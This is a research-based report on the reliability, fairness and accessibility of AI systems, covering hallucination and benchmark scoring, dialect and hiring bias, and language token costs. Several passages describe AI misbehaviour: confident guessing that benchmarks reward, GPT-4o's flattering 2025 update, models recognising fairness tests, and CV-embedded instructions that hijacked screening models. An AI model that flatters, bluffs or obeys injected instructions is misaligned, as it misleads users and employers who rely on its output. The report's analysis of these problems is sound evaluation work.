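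The same arithmetic helps in interpreting METR's "time horizons". METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It also estimates a shorter horizon for 80% success. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. An agent that completed five-hour tasks half the time could then reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. Actual agents needn't follow this rule exactly, but a person who wants to hand over a job without checking on it should care far more about the 80% or 99% figure than about the more widely publicized 50% figure.

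How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews what the system produces, from automation, in which its output takes effect directly. They think coding assistants spread widely while still unreliable partly because programmers could reject bad suggestions. For agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks, they want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, or between one failure in 1,000 attempts and one in 100,000. In March 2026 they told the US government that no current agent came close to that level.

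However, reviewing a tool's output can use up the time that the tool was supposed to save. The work of checking was one of the complaints in Anthropic's survey.

### Why language models guess

AI agents are often unreliable because they confidently state things that are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

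Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the date appears only once in the training data, the model has little to learn from. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear just once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong right after pretraining. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

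A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". The developers' later training should encourage that, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to prefer a model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

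Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and announce the penalty in advance. If an answer should be worth giving only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, the penalty for an error should be *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper itself prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its formula.)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.8 minus 0.6). At 75%, the average is zero. At 60%, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so the model scores better by responding "I don't know."

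Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the mainstream benchmarks that companies compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have too little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing. Some national exams already penalise wrong answers in a similar way.

Rewarding only right answers is a problem in training as well as in published tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that this is a standard choice for training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also discusses scoring rules that reward honest confidence. One simple rule penalises the square of the gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Under this rule, a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time and says so, its average penalty is 0.21. If it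 claims to be certain, the penalty rises to 0.30.

Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a developer. OpenAI chooses how to train its own models and could penalise guessing however the leaderboards score it. The incentive to guess is still real, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind it. But the argument can't establish how much hallucination would disappear if every benchmark changed its scoring.

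The Princeton results suggest a limit to the new rule's benefits. To benefit, a model has to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. This ability, called discrimination, has barely improved on GAIA. A model that was 80% confident in every answer would answer every question at a 75% threshold and refuse every question at a 90% threshold. Refusing more questions also isn't always better, since someone with no other source of advice may get more from a tentative answer than from none.

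### Wrong answers about the news

Connecting a model to a search engine can reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing useful. A model can also misread what it finds or credit it to the wrong source. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC looked for such errors in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

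EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

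An answer could count towards the 45% for attributing a true statement to the wrong source, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. The 20% figure for accuracy problems matters more to someone who only wants to know what happened, while the 31% figure for sourcing problems matters more to a newspaper credited with a claim it never made. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for the public's attention, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information and media. These interests don't make the journalists' judgements wrong, but it would help to know how many faults they would have found in an ordinary news bulletin.

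The study also describes assistants as they were in 2025. The results showed some improvement over a smaller round that the BBC had published that February, and the broadcasters said they were looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeated tests would be especially useful for judging the case for putting today's users first, because they would show whether companies were fixing a known problem without outside pressure. As an indication of who is exposed, the study cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of people who follow news online got it from AI assistants in 2025, and 15% of those under 25.

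### When the answer is what the user wants to hear

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which reply is better. People often prefer a reply that praises them or confirms what they already think, so the training can teach a model to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

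Sycophancy, like guessing, is a side effect of what developers reward. Rewarding correct answers also encourages models to bluff, and rewarding approval encourages them to flatter. Users are likely to report a false citation once they discover it, but flattery may please them, so a company that watches only its satisfaction scores could mistake flattery for an improvement.

The people most at risk may be those who have nobody else to contradict the chatbot. Some people in Anthropic's survey used Claude for emotional support during war or after a death. A bereaved woman valued Claude's unlimited patience and said she had neither friends nor family to confide in. A user in South Korea talked to Claude more as a friendship became strained, because it seemed to understand, and later regretted it: "I should have talked with that friend, not you." The friendship ended. These accounts show why a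 pleasant conversation is a poor measure of whether a system has served its user well, though they don't prove that Claude flattered anyone, and many people in such situations were grateful for the help.

The Princeton metrics might not detect this fault, because an agent that told every customer their business plan was brilliant could still be consistent and robust.

### Will more capable models become reliable anyway?

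Reliability may not need separate work. An agent that never fails is consistent by definition and can truthfully claim complete confidence. If capability keeps rising quickly, developers might make systems reliable as a side effect, and campaigners could put their effort elsewhere.

The Princeton team designed its metrics so that greater accuracy wouldn't automatically mean greater reliability, but the two can't be entirely separate. An agent that is 60% accurate could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.04. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, because fewer failures leave less room for outcomes to vary.

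Rabanser and colleagues accept that they could be wrong. They calculated that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. They base this judgement on engineering experience, and the data don't yet show whether it is right.

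Their better argument is that the objection holds only for agents that almost never fail, and nobody is using agents like that. GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of the airline tasks. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so they keep failing at something. Two agents with the same accuracy can then differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. Princeton's *Key Findings* adds that larger models tended to be better calibrated but often less consistent, which is hard to explain if all kinds of reliability follow from capability.

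Rabanser and colleagues think the improvement in calibration and rule-following suggests that developers trained for those qualities on purpose, and that consistency would improve too if developers made it a target. But the companies keep their training methods secret, so the improvement might equally be a by-product of better models. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stake in the result, because slow progress in reliability would help explain why AI has spread slowly, as their normal technology view predicts. To guard against bias, the team chose its metrics before running any experiments. But it used only two benchmarks and ran the agents in one way on each, so other researchers could still reach a different result.

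For now, the evidence favours treating reliability as a separate goal, at least for agents that act without supervision. A company deciding this year whether to let an agent issue refunds can't rely on the accuracy a future model may reach, but it can run the same request five times, reword it, and check whether the agent gives the same answer.

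## Making systems fair

An AI system can be unfair to its users, for instance by giving worse answers to people who write English as a second language. It can also be unfair to people who never use it. For example, an employer's software may reject a job applicant's CV, and the applicant may never learn that a program was involved.

### Worse answers to less fluent requests

A quality-of-service gap is a difference in how well a system works for different groups of users. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked for one affecting people with limited English. They began with about 174,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots in English or Chinese, then used a language model to translate the Chinese requests into English several times, at different levels of skill. Each version had a target level from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities that teachers use to mark learners'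 essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions, all requests for help with writing tasks such as messages, summaries and stories.

The researchers gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another language model grade the answers out of five. They also gave the grader a good translation of each request so it could judge the answer against what the user meant.

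The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they reproduced weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is poor could get back one that is correctly spelled but still reads badly. Poorly written requests also got less useful answers overall. Each extra point a request scored on one quality was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, depending on the quality. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

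Content and mechanics mattered most, perhaps because they determine how clear a request is. Language models also tend to match a user's style, which suits casual conversation but doesn't help someone who wants their writing improved.

Part of the effect may have little to do with English, because a low score for content means the request is vague, and a human assistant would also answer a vague request worse. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. That result suggests the five qualities are hard to separate. No learners of English wrote the test requests, and the grader's scores correlated only moderately with those of human judges (0.55). The general finding therefore deserves more trust than the ranking of the five qualities.

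The paper's advice is to write clearer requests, which leaves the work to the people least able to do it. The researchers didn't test any change to the models. A chatbot could restate an unclear request or ask a question before answering, but someone would have to measure whether that narrows the gap. The experiment also covered only first answers. Users can often get a better one by trying again, but that takes extra time that fluent speakers don't have to spend.

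### When an agent gets the order wrong

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited real people to test a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. Each person chatted with the agent and tried to complete four online-shopping tasks from τ-bench, such as exchanging a keyboard for a similar one. Some of the American participants were Black and mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The other Americans were White and mostly used standard American English.

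The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of AAVE, a gap of 11.2 percentage points. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was about 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and nearly 19 among those over 55, although only 22 AAVE speakers over 55 took part. The agent completed between 43.5% and 46.2% of tasks for young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries could easily have arisen by chance.

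In 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, compared with 25.2% for speakers of standard American English. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length, so the gap probably isn't just because AAVE speakers said less. But the researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and blamed the user alone for 62% of them. That count combines all the groups, so it doesn't show whether AAVE speakers' tasks failed for the same reasons. The study also can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because every AAVE speaker was Black and every speaker of standard American English was White.

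Even when the user was at fault, the agent could often have done better. Customers leave things out and misread instructions, so a good shop assistant checks before placing the order.

Companies could easily miss this gap because developers usually test such agents on customers simulated by another language model. The simulated customers in this study used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as people did. Their predictions of the agent's success were off by an average of 20 points for AAVE speakers, compared with 12 for speakers of standard American English. The Princeton tests measured GPT-5.5's robustness to rewording using paraphrases that a language model had helped to write, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well that agent would handle AAVE.

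Seshadri and colleagues tried to make the simulation more accurate by telling the simulated customers to be less polite. This brought the predictions about 5 points closer to the real results for AAVE speakers but moved them about 2 points further away for speakers of standard American English. The change did not improve the agent itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may serve AAVE speakers better, but a company would have to test its agent with people who speak the dialect to find out.

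### Auditing software that reads CVs

*Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of face-classification software, counted errors by comparing the software's output with known correct answers. Errors in hiring can't be counted this way, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Auditors use a method from labour economics in which they prepare two applications that are identical except for the name, and check whether both get the same answer. In a 2004 American experiment, applications with typically White names got 50% more callbacks from employers than those with typically Black names.

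Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 such pairs and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Of the 13 models released since the start of 2024, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Most of these newer models also favoured women.

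The researchers suspect that developers changed the training that follows pretraining, first overcorrecting and then coming closer to neutral. This is plausible, but only one model in the study dates from 2023, which is weak evidence for how the whole industry changed. Reversing a bias also doesn't make a screener fair, because an employer that rejects applicants for having White-sounding names is still judging them by their names.

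Other audits from 2026 found even less bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models had to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no bias by name in four models, including with Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

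A model might behave well only because the test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names. The models ranked the copies equally, but when asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models mentioned such a test only 2% of the time, and there was still no reliable gap in rankings between the names. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage data were not.

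The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. Those listed first gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, and Roy and colleagues also found that order affected which of two CVs a model chose. An employer can spread this advantage evenly by shuffling the list, or avoid it by scoring each CV separately.

Names are also a weak signal of who someone is. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports large gaps in candidates' scores from six open-weight models when the wording of the job advertisement changed. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's sex or race. Real CVs seldom carry such a label, so the experiment may exaggerate the bias in real hiring, but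 it shows that a model can pass a test based on names and still discriminate. A candidate's dialect or photograph might also affect scores.

Some fixes have clearer results. Job applicants have begun to put instructions to the screening software in their CVs, which gives an advantage to anyone who knows the trick. In tests by Roy and colleagues, such instructions worked up to about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the employer's rules from the applicant's text could cut that to below 6%, though the benefit varied between models. Adding a human reviewer is less dependable. In an earlier experiment cited by Roy and colleagues, biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people checking them.

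The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether the software can pick good employees, since choosing candidates at random would also pass all these name tests. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says he knows of no seller of hiring software that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance, although many advertise that they have passed bias audits. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video-interview program, found that adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised the candidate's score.

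### Why fairness measures conflict

The best-known dispute about fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. But Black and White defendants with the same risk score reoffended at about the same rate, so by that measure COMPAS was fair.

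Both claims can be true, because the two measures depend on each other. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who really will be rearrested. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FNR (the false negative rate) the share of those later rearrested whom the program missed. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people flagged among those who will not be rearrested, is then

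false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms, or one for every four correct flags if PPV is 0.8. Dividing the false alarms by 1 − *p* expresses them as a share of the people who will not be rearrested.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

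| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be arrested later in both groups, and the program misses the same share of future arrests in each. But among people who would not be arrested, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

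The court could also require a 5% false positive rate for Group A. If PPV stayed at 0.8, the program would miss 400 of that group's 500 future arrests instead of 100. Or the court could let the false positive rate in Group B rise to 20%. The program would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group, and only half of its flags there would be correct. A better program would make fewer mistakes in both groups. But while the base rates differ, it can't equalise all three measures unless it produces no false positives.

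People therefore have to decide which mistakes are worse and who should bear them. The answer may depend on what the court does when a program flags someone. If the court sends a reminder about the hearing, a false alarm does almost no harm, but if it jails the person, they can lose their job. Narayanan describes a survey in which two legal scholars asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The scholars concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing program can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

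The base rate may be unfair. Courts know who was rearrested, which is different from who committed a crime, and police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily. If officers watch Group A more closely, some of the difference in the table comes from heavier policing. A program could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how dangerous Group A is.

Narayanan thinks unequal error rates are a useful warning that something is wrong, but he doesn't want engineers to treat any fairness formula as a target. He argues that deciding how far a company or court should compensate for past injustice is a job for democratic politics.

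### The case against predicting what people will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then helps decide what happens to that person. They argue that many such programs would be objectionable even if their predictions were good. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania, the HireVue hiring platform and the lender Upstart.

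One objection is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Extra teaching would help only her. A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a judge might set a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail could make reoffending more likely.

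A program may also predict the wrong thing accurately. ImpactPro, a program from the health company Optum, chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. People with poor access to doctors cost less to treat than equally ill people with better access. More accurate cost predictions wouldn't help them, because the program would still be using cost as a measure of need.

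Other objections concern accuracy. One hospital model learned that asthma patients were less likely to be readmitted, but they had done well because doctors had often put them in intensive care. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 pieces of information about each defendant. So did a simple formula that used only two. Wang and colleagues think much of people's future can't be predicted accurately by any method, partly because some crimes are committed on impulse.

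They also want anyone who receives a decision to get an explanation and a real chance to appeal. The parents whom the Dutch authorities wrongly accused of fraud often had no way to correct false data about themselves. But explaining decisions and hearing appeals requires staff, and employers and governments often buy these programs to reduce staffing costs.

Wang and colleagues don't want to ban every such program, and they accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday. Like the AI Now Institute, they want developers of the more serious systems to prove that those systems are justified before anyone uses them. Their evidence for some of the eight programs is incomplete, partly, they say, because companies are secretive. Their argument applies less directly to a language model that checks a CV against a list of requirements, because that model assesses qualifications rather than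 forecasting a career.

### Human decisions are biased too

If a court or an employer stops using a program, a person has to make the decision instead, and people are inconsistent and often prejudiced. Several of the newer models that Gao and colleagues studied treated applicants with different names more equally than American employers did in field experiments, though this is a narrow test. Bias is also easier to detect in one program than in thousands of separate managers, and probably easier to correct. Amazon scrapped a CV screener after finding that it was biased against women.

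The most impressive evidence on this side is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Narayanan quotes. They simulated replacing judges with an algorithm in deciding whom to detain before trial. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

If courts achieved even half of that, refusing to use the algorithm would leave many people in jail for no good reason. But in a real court, a judge decides what to do with the score. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been.

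A prejudiced manager can turn an applicant away from one company, but a fault in widely used hiring software could hurt that applicant's chances at many. According to Gao and colleagues, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

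There are also alternatives to having a program or an unaided person decide. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets the requirements for a job or a college place. They accept that a lottery would be wrong for bail, where they suggest that courts could help defendants get to their hearings, which may achieve more than better predicting who will miss them.

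## Making systems accessible

Even an accurate chatbot that treats all its users alike is no help to someone who has no internet connection, can't afford to use it, or speaks a language it handles badly. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) notes that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. By the second half of 2025, adoption was growing twice as fast in the richer countries of the global North as in the global South.

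### Connection, devices and price

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Many others have only a phone, which is a poor tool for comparing documents or writing a long report. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in Argentina that required a personal computer, a requirement that kept out slightly more people with less education.

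Most chatbots have a free version, usually with tighter limits or a weaker model. A $20 monthly subscription would cost a minimum-wage worker in Argentina about 17 hours' pay, based on the exchange rate and minimum wage that Cruces and colleagues give. It would cost a US worker on the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour less than three hours' pay.

Exchange rates add to the problem for anyone building a service on a foreign model, because the large American developers charge in dollars. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that a dollar cost about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. A Nigerian company whose bill in dollars stayed the same would have paid about 51% more in naira.

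### Disability

The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.3 billion people, or one in six, have a significant disability. Whether they can use a chatbot often depends on details that other users don't notice. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads out the labels in a page's code, so a button without a label is useless to them. Voice control helps someone who can't type, unless the software fails to recognise speech that a stroke or cerebral palsy has altered. A deaf person needs captions for a spoken reply.

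AI can also remove barriers. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers, added image descriptions from GPT-4 in 2023. A user can photograph a letter or a tin of food and ask what is written on it without waiting for a volunteer. But blind users often can't compare the description with the picture, so a hallucination about a medicine label is more dangerous for them than for sighted people. Keeping the volunteers lets users check a description with someone who can see the picture.

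### Languages that models handle badly

The International AI Safety Report (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts worked on, collects evidence that language models work best in English. In one evaluation of 83 languages, models performed much worse in those with non-Latin scripts or little material online. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopia. Translation alone wouldn't close this gap in cultural knowledge, because an answer in fluent Amharic can still be wrong about life in Ethiopia. These studies predate the report's release in February, so the newest models may do better.

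Poor performance seems to discourage use. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that adoption in countries where most people speak languages with little online text is 20% lower than one would expect from their income, internet access and demographics.

### Why some languages cost more

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. English dominates most such samples, so a common English word becomes a single token, while a word in Marathi, a major language of western India, may break into several.

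This matters because companies that sell access to a model charge by the token. They also limit how many tokens the model can take in at once, a limit called the context window. Researchers measure the difference between languages with a simple ratio:

token premium = tokens for a text in the language / tokens for the same text in English

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts for 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. With DeepSeek's tokenizer, Marathi needs three times as many tokens as English for the same text. At the same price per token, a Marathi text costs three times as much, and only a third as much of it fits in the context window. The model also takes about three times as long to write an equivalent reply, if it produces tokens at a constant speed.

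Arimbur and colleagues consider a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month. If each conversation takes 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English, the monthly bill from DeepSeek would be about 6,800 rupees ($72) in English and 20,400 rupees ($216) in Marathi.

When a chatbot is free, the developer pays this bill instead of the user, and so has a reason to serve English speakers first. The user still waits longer for an answer, and in a long conversation the chatbot runs out of room for earlier messages sooner.

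### How large the gap is now

The gap has shrunk for many languages since GPT-4, though not for all. The table gives token premiums from Arimbur and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text the same way as V3.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
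| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the premium for Hindi by two thirds but slightly raised it for Santali, which has its own script. Sarvam, an Indian company, reduced the premium for Santali to 1.81. The large premiums therefore come mostly from developers' choices rather than from the languages themselves. Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has designed a competing tokenizer, but others can check their published code and counts.

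The exact premium depends on the text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) put Bengali's premium at 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 1.72 in the table. Even at the lower figure, a 128,000-token window would hold the equivalent of only about 82,000 tokens.

People who use AI in European languages other than English also pay extra. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) checked seven tokenizers from widely used 2026 models, including those of GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 and the fifth generation of Claude, and found that French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English. He could test six of the tokenizers on 124 translations of the same news articles. The median translation needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as the English version, depending on the tokenizer.

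Part of the French premium arises because the French translations were longer, with 18% more characters than the English originals. OpenAI's tokenizer also used about 15% more tokens per character for French, which brings the total to 1.36 times as many tokens as English (1.18 × 1.15). With equal tokens per character, French would still have needed 18% more tokens.

Agents can make the difference larger, because many of them send the whole history of a job back to the model at every step. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro requests of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 per million for longer ones. In Serval's simulation, requests for the same job passed 200,000 tokens at step 29 in French and step 41 in English. Between those steps, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as its English equivalent.

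Some African languages with their own scripts also have very high premiums. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Somide found premiums of 1.35 for Hausa and 1.85 for Yoruba, but 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. He compared tokens per word, which overstates the premium for languages that express in one word what English expresses in several. This probably inflates the Amharic figure but is unlikely to explain most of it. With Google's Gemma 4, the Amharic premium was only 2.47, but the N'Ko premium was nearly the same as with GPT-5.

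Languages with a high premium often get worse answers too. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 models on exam questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, though only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Scarce training text could cause both problems, so a better tokenizer alone might make a language cheaper to use without improving the answers much.

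### What people use a free chatbot for

Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which was free and available almost everywhere. Their sample has 686,722 conversations from April to September 2024, held by 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories. They included at most 250 people from each place, so that large countries wouldn't dominate the sample, and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. They used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose.

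Schoolwork was the most common main use in two thirds of the countries, and its share tended to be higher in poorer ones. The rank correlation between a country's income and schoolwork's share was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as income rose. Paid work and job hunting showed a weaker version of the same pattern (−0.38), while leisure's share tended to be higher in richer countries (0.69).

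This is close to the opposite of what researchers found in the early years of the internet, when disadvantaged users spent more of their time on entertainment. It might mean that AI is helping people in poor countries catch up. But students may have been the first to try chatbots in those countries, while professionals in rich countries may have moved to paid products and used Copilot only for casual questions. "Schoolwork" also includes students pasting in an assignment and copying the answer.

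People in Asia and Africa used English with Copilot far more than their countries' estimated knowledge of English would predict. They rarely used another language unless models scored at least about 65 in it on a multilingual exam, and above that level use tended to rise with the score. Models averaged 64.6 in European and American languages, 58.1 in Asian and Pacific ones and 41.3 in African ones, which were almost absent from the conversations.

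The study can't prove that poor performance caused this, since people may also prefer English for schoolwork assigned in English. Models have also improved since 2024. If performance is the reason, though, people who knew no English are probably missing from the data, because they had little reason to come back for a fifth conversation.

### What AI does for people with less schooling

Even someone with a computer and a suitable chatbot may not know what to ask it. Cruces and colleagues tested how much formal education matters by giving 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 the same office task. Participants got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, and had to diagnose it from a short report and propose a solution. A random half of them got an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The researchers counted participants as less educated if they had finished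 school but completed less than half of any later course.

Without AI, 49.5% of the less-educated group and 64.7% of the more-educated group found the root cause of the problem. With AI, the figures were 84.1% and 88.1%, so the gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 4. AI closed about three quarters of the gap in the overall score, which also covered the proposed solution and the writing, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

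Part of that result is the assistant's own work, since 64% of the participants who used it pasted its text into their answer in full. The experiment didn't measure wages, and a worker who sends an email the assistant wrote may not earn more if an employer can get the same email directly from the assistant.

It also didn't show that people had acquired the skill themselves. When the researchers took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions, less-educated people who had used it did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, but still trailed the more-educated group by 0.20. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, those who had spent little time on the task did much worse than those who had spent longer. This suggests that effort matters, although people chose how hard to work.

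Participants also had unusual help, since they got a short tutorial and the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant. At home, people have to work out which documents the chatbot needs. The more-educated group had more experience with AI (77% had used it before, compared with 68% of the others) and gave the assistant more detailed instructions.

A trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs, which Cruces and colleagues cite, had less encouraging results. Access to an AI business adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, because people whose businesses were already doing well gained and those who were struggling lost. The Argentine participants had one problem to solve and were given all the facts, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide which problem to ask about and which advice to ignore. Education and experience may matter most in making those decisions.

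### Remedies so far

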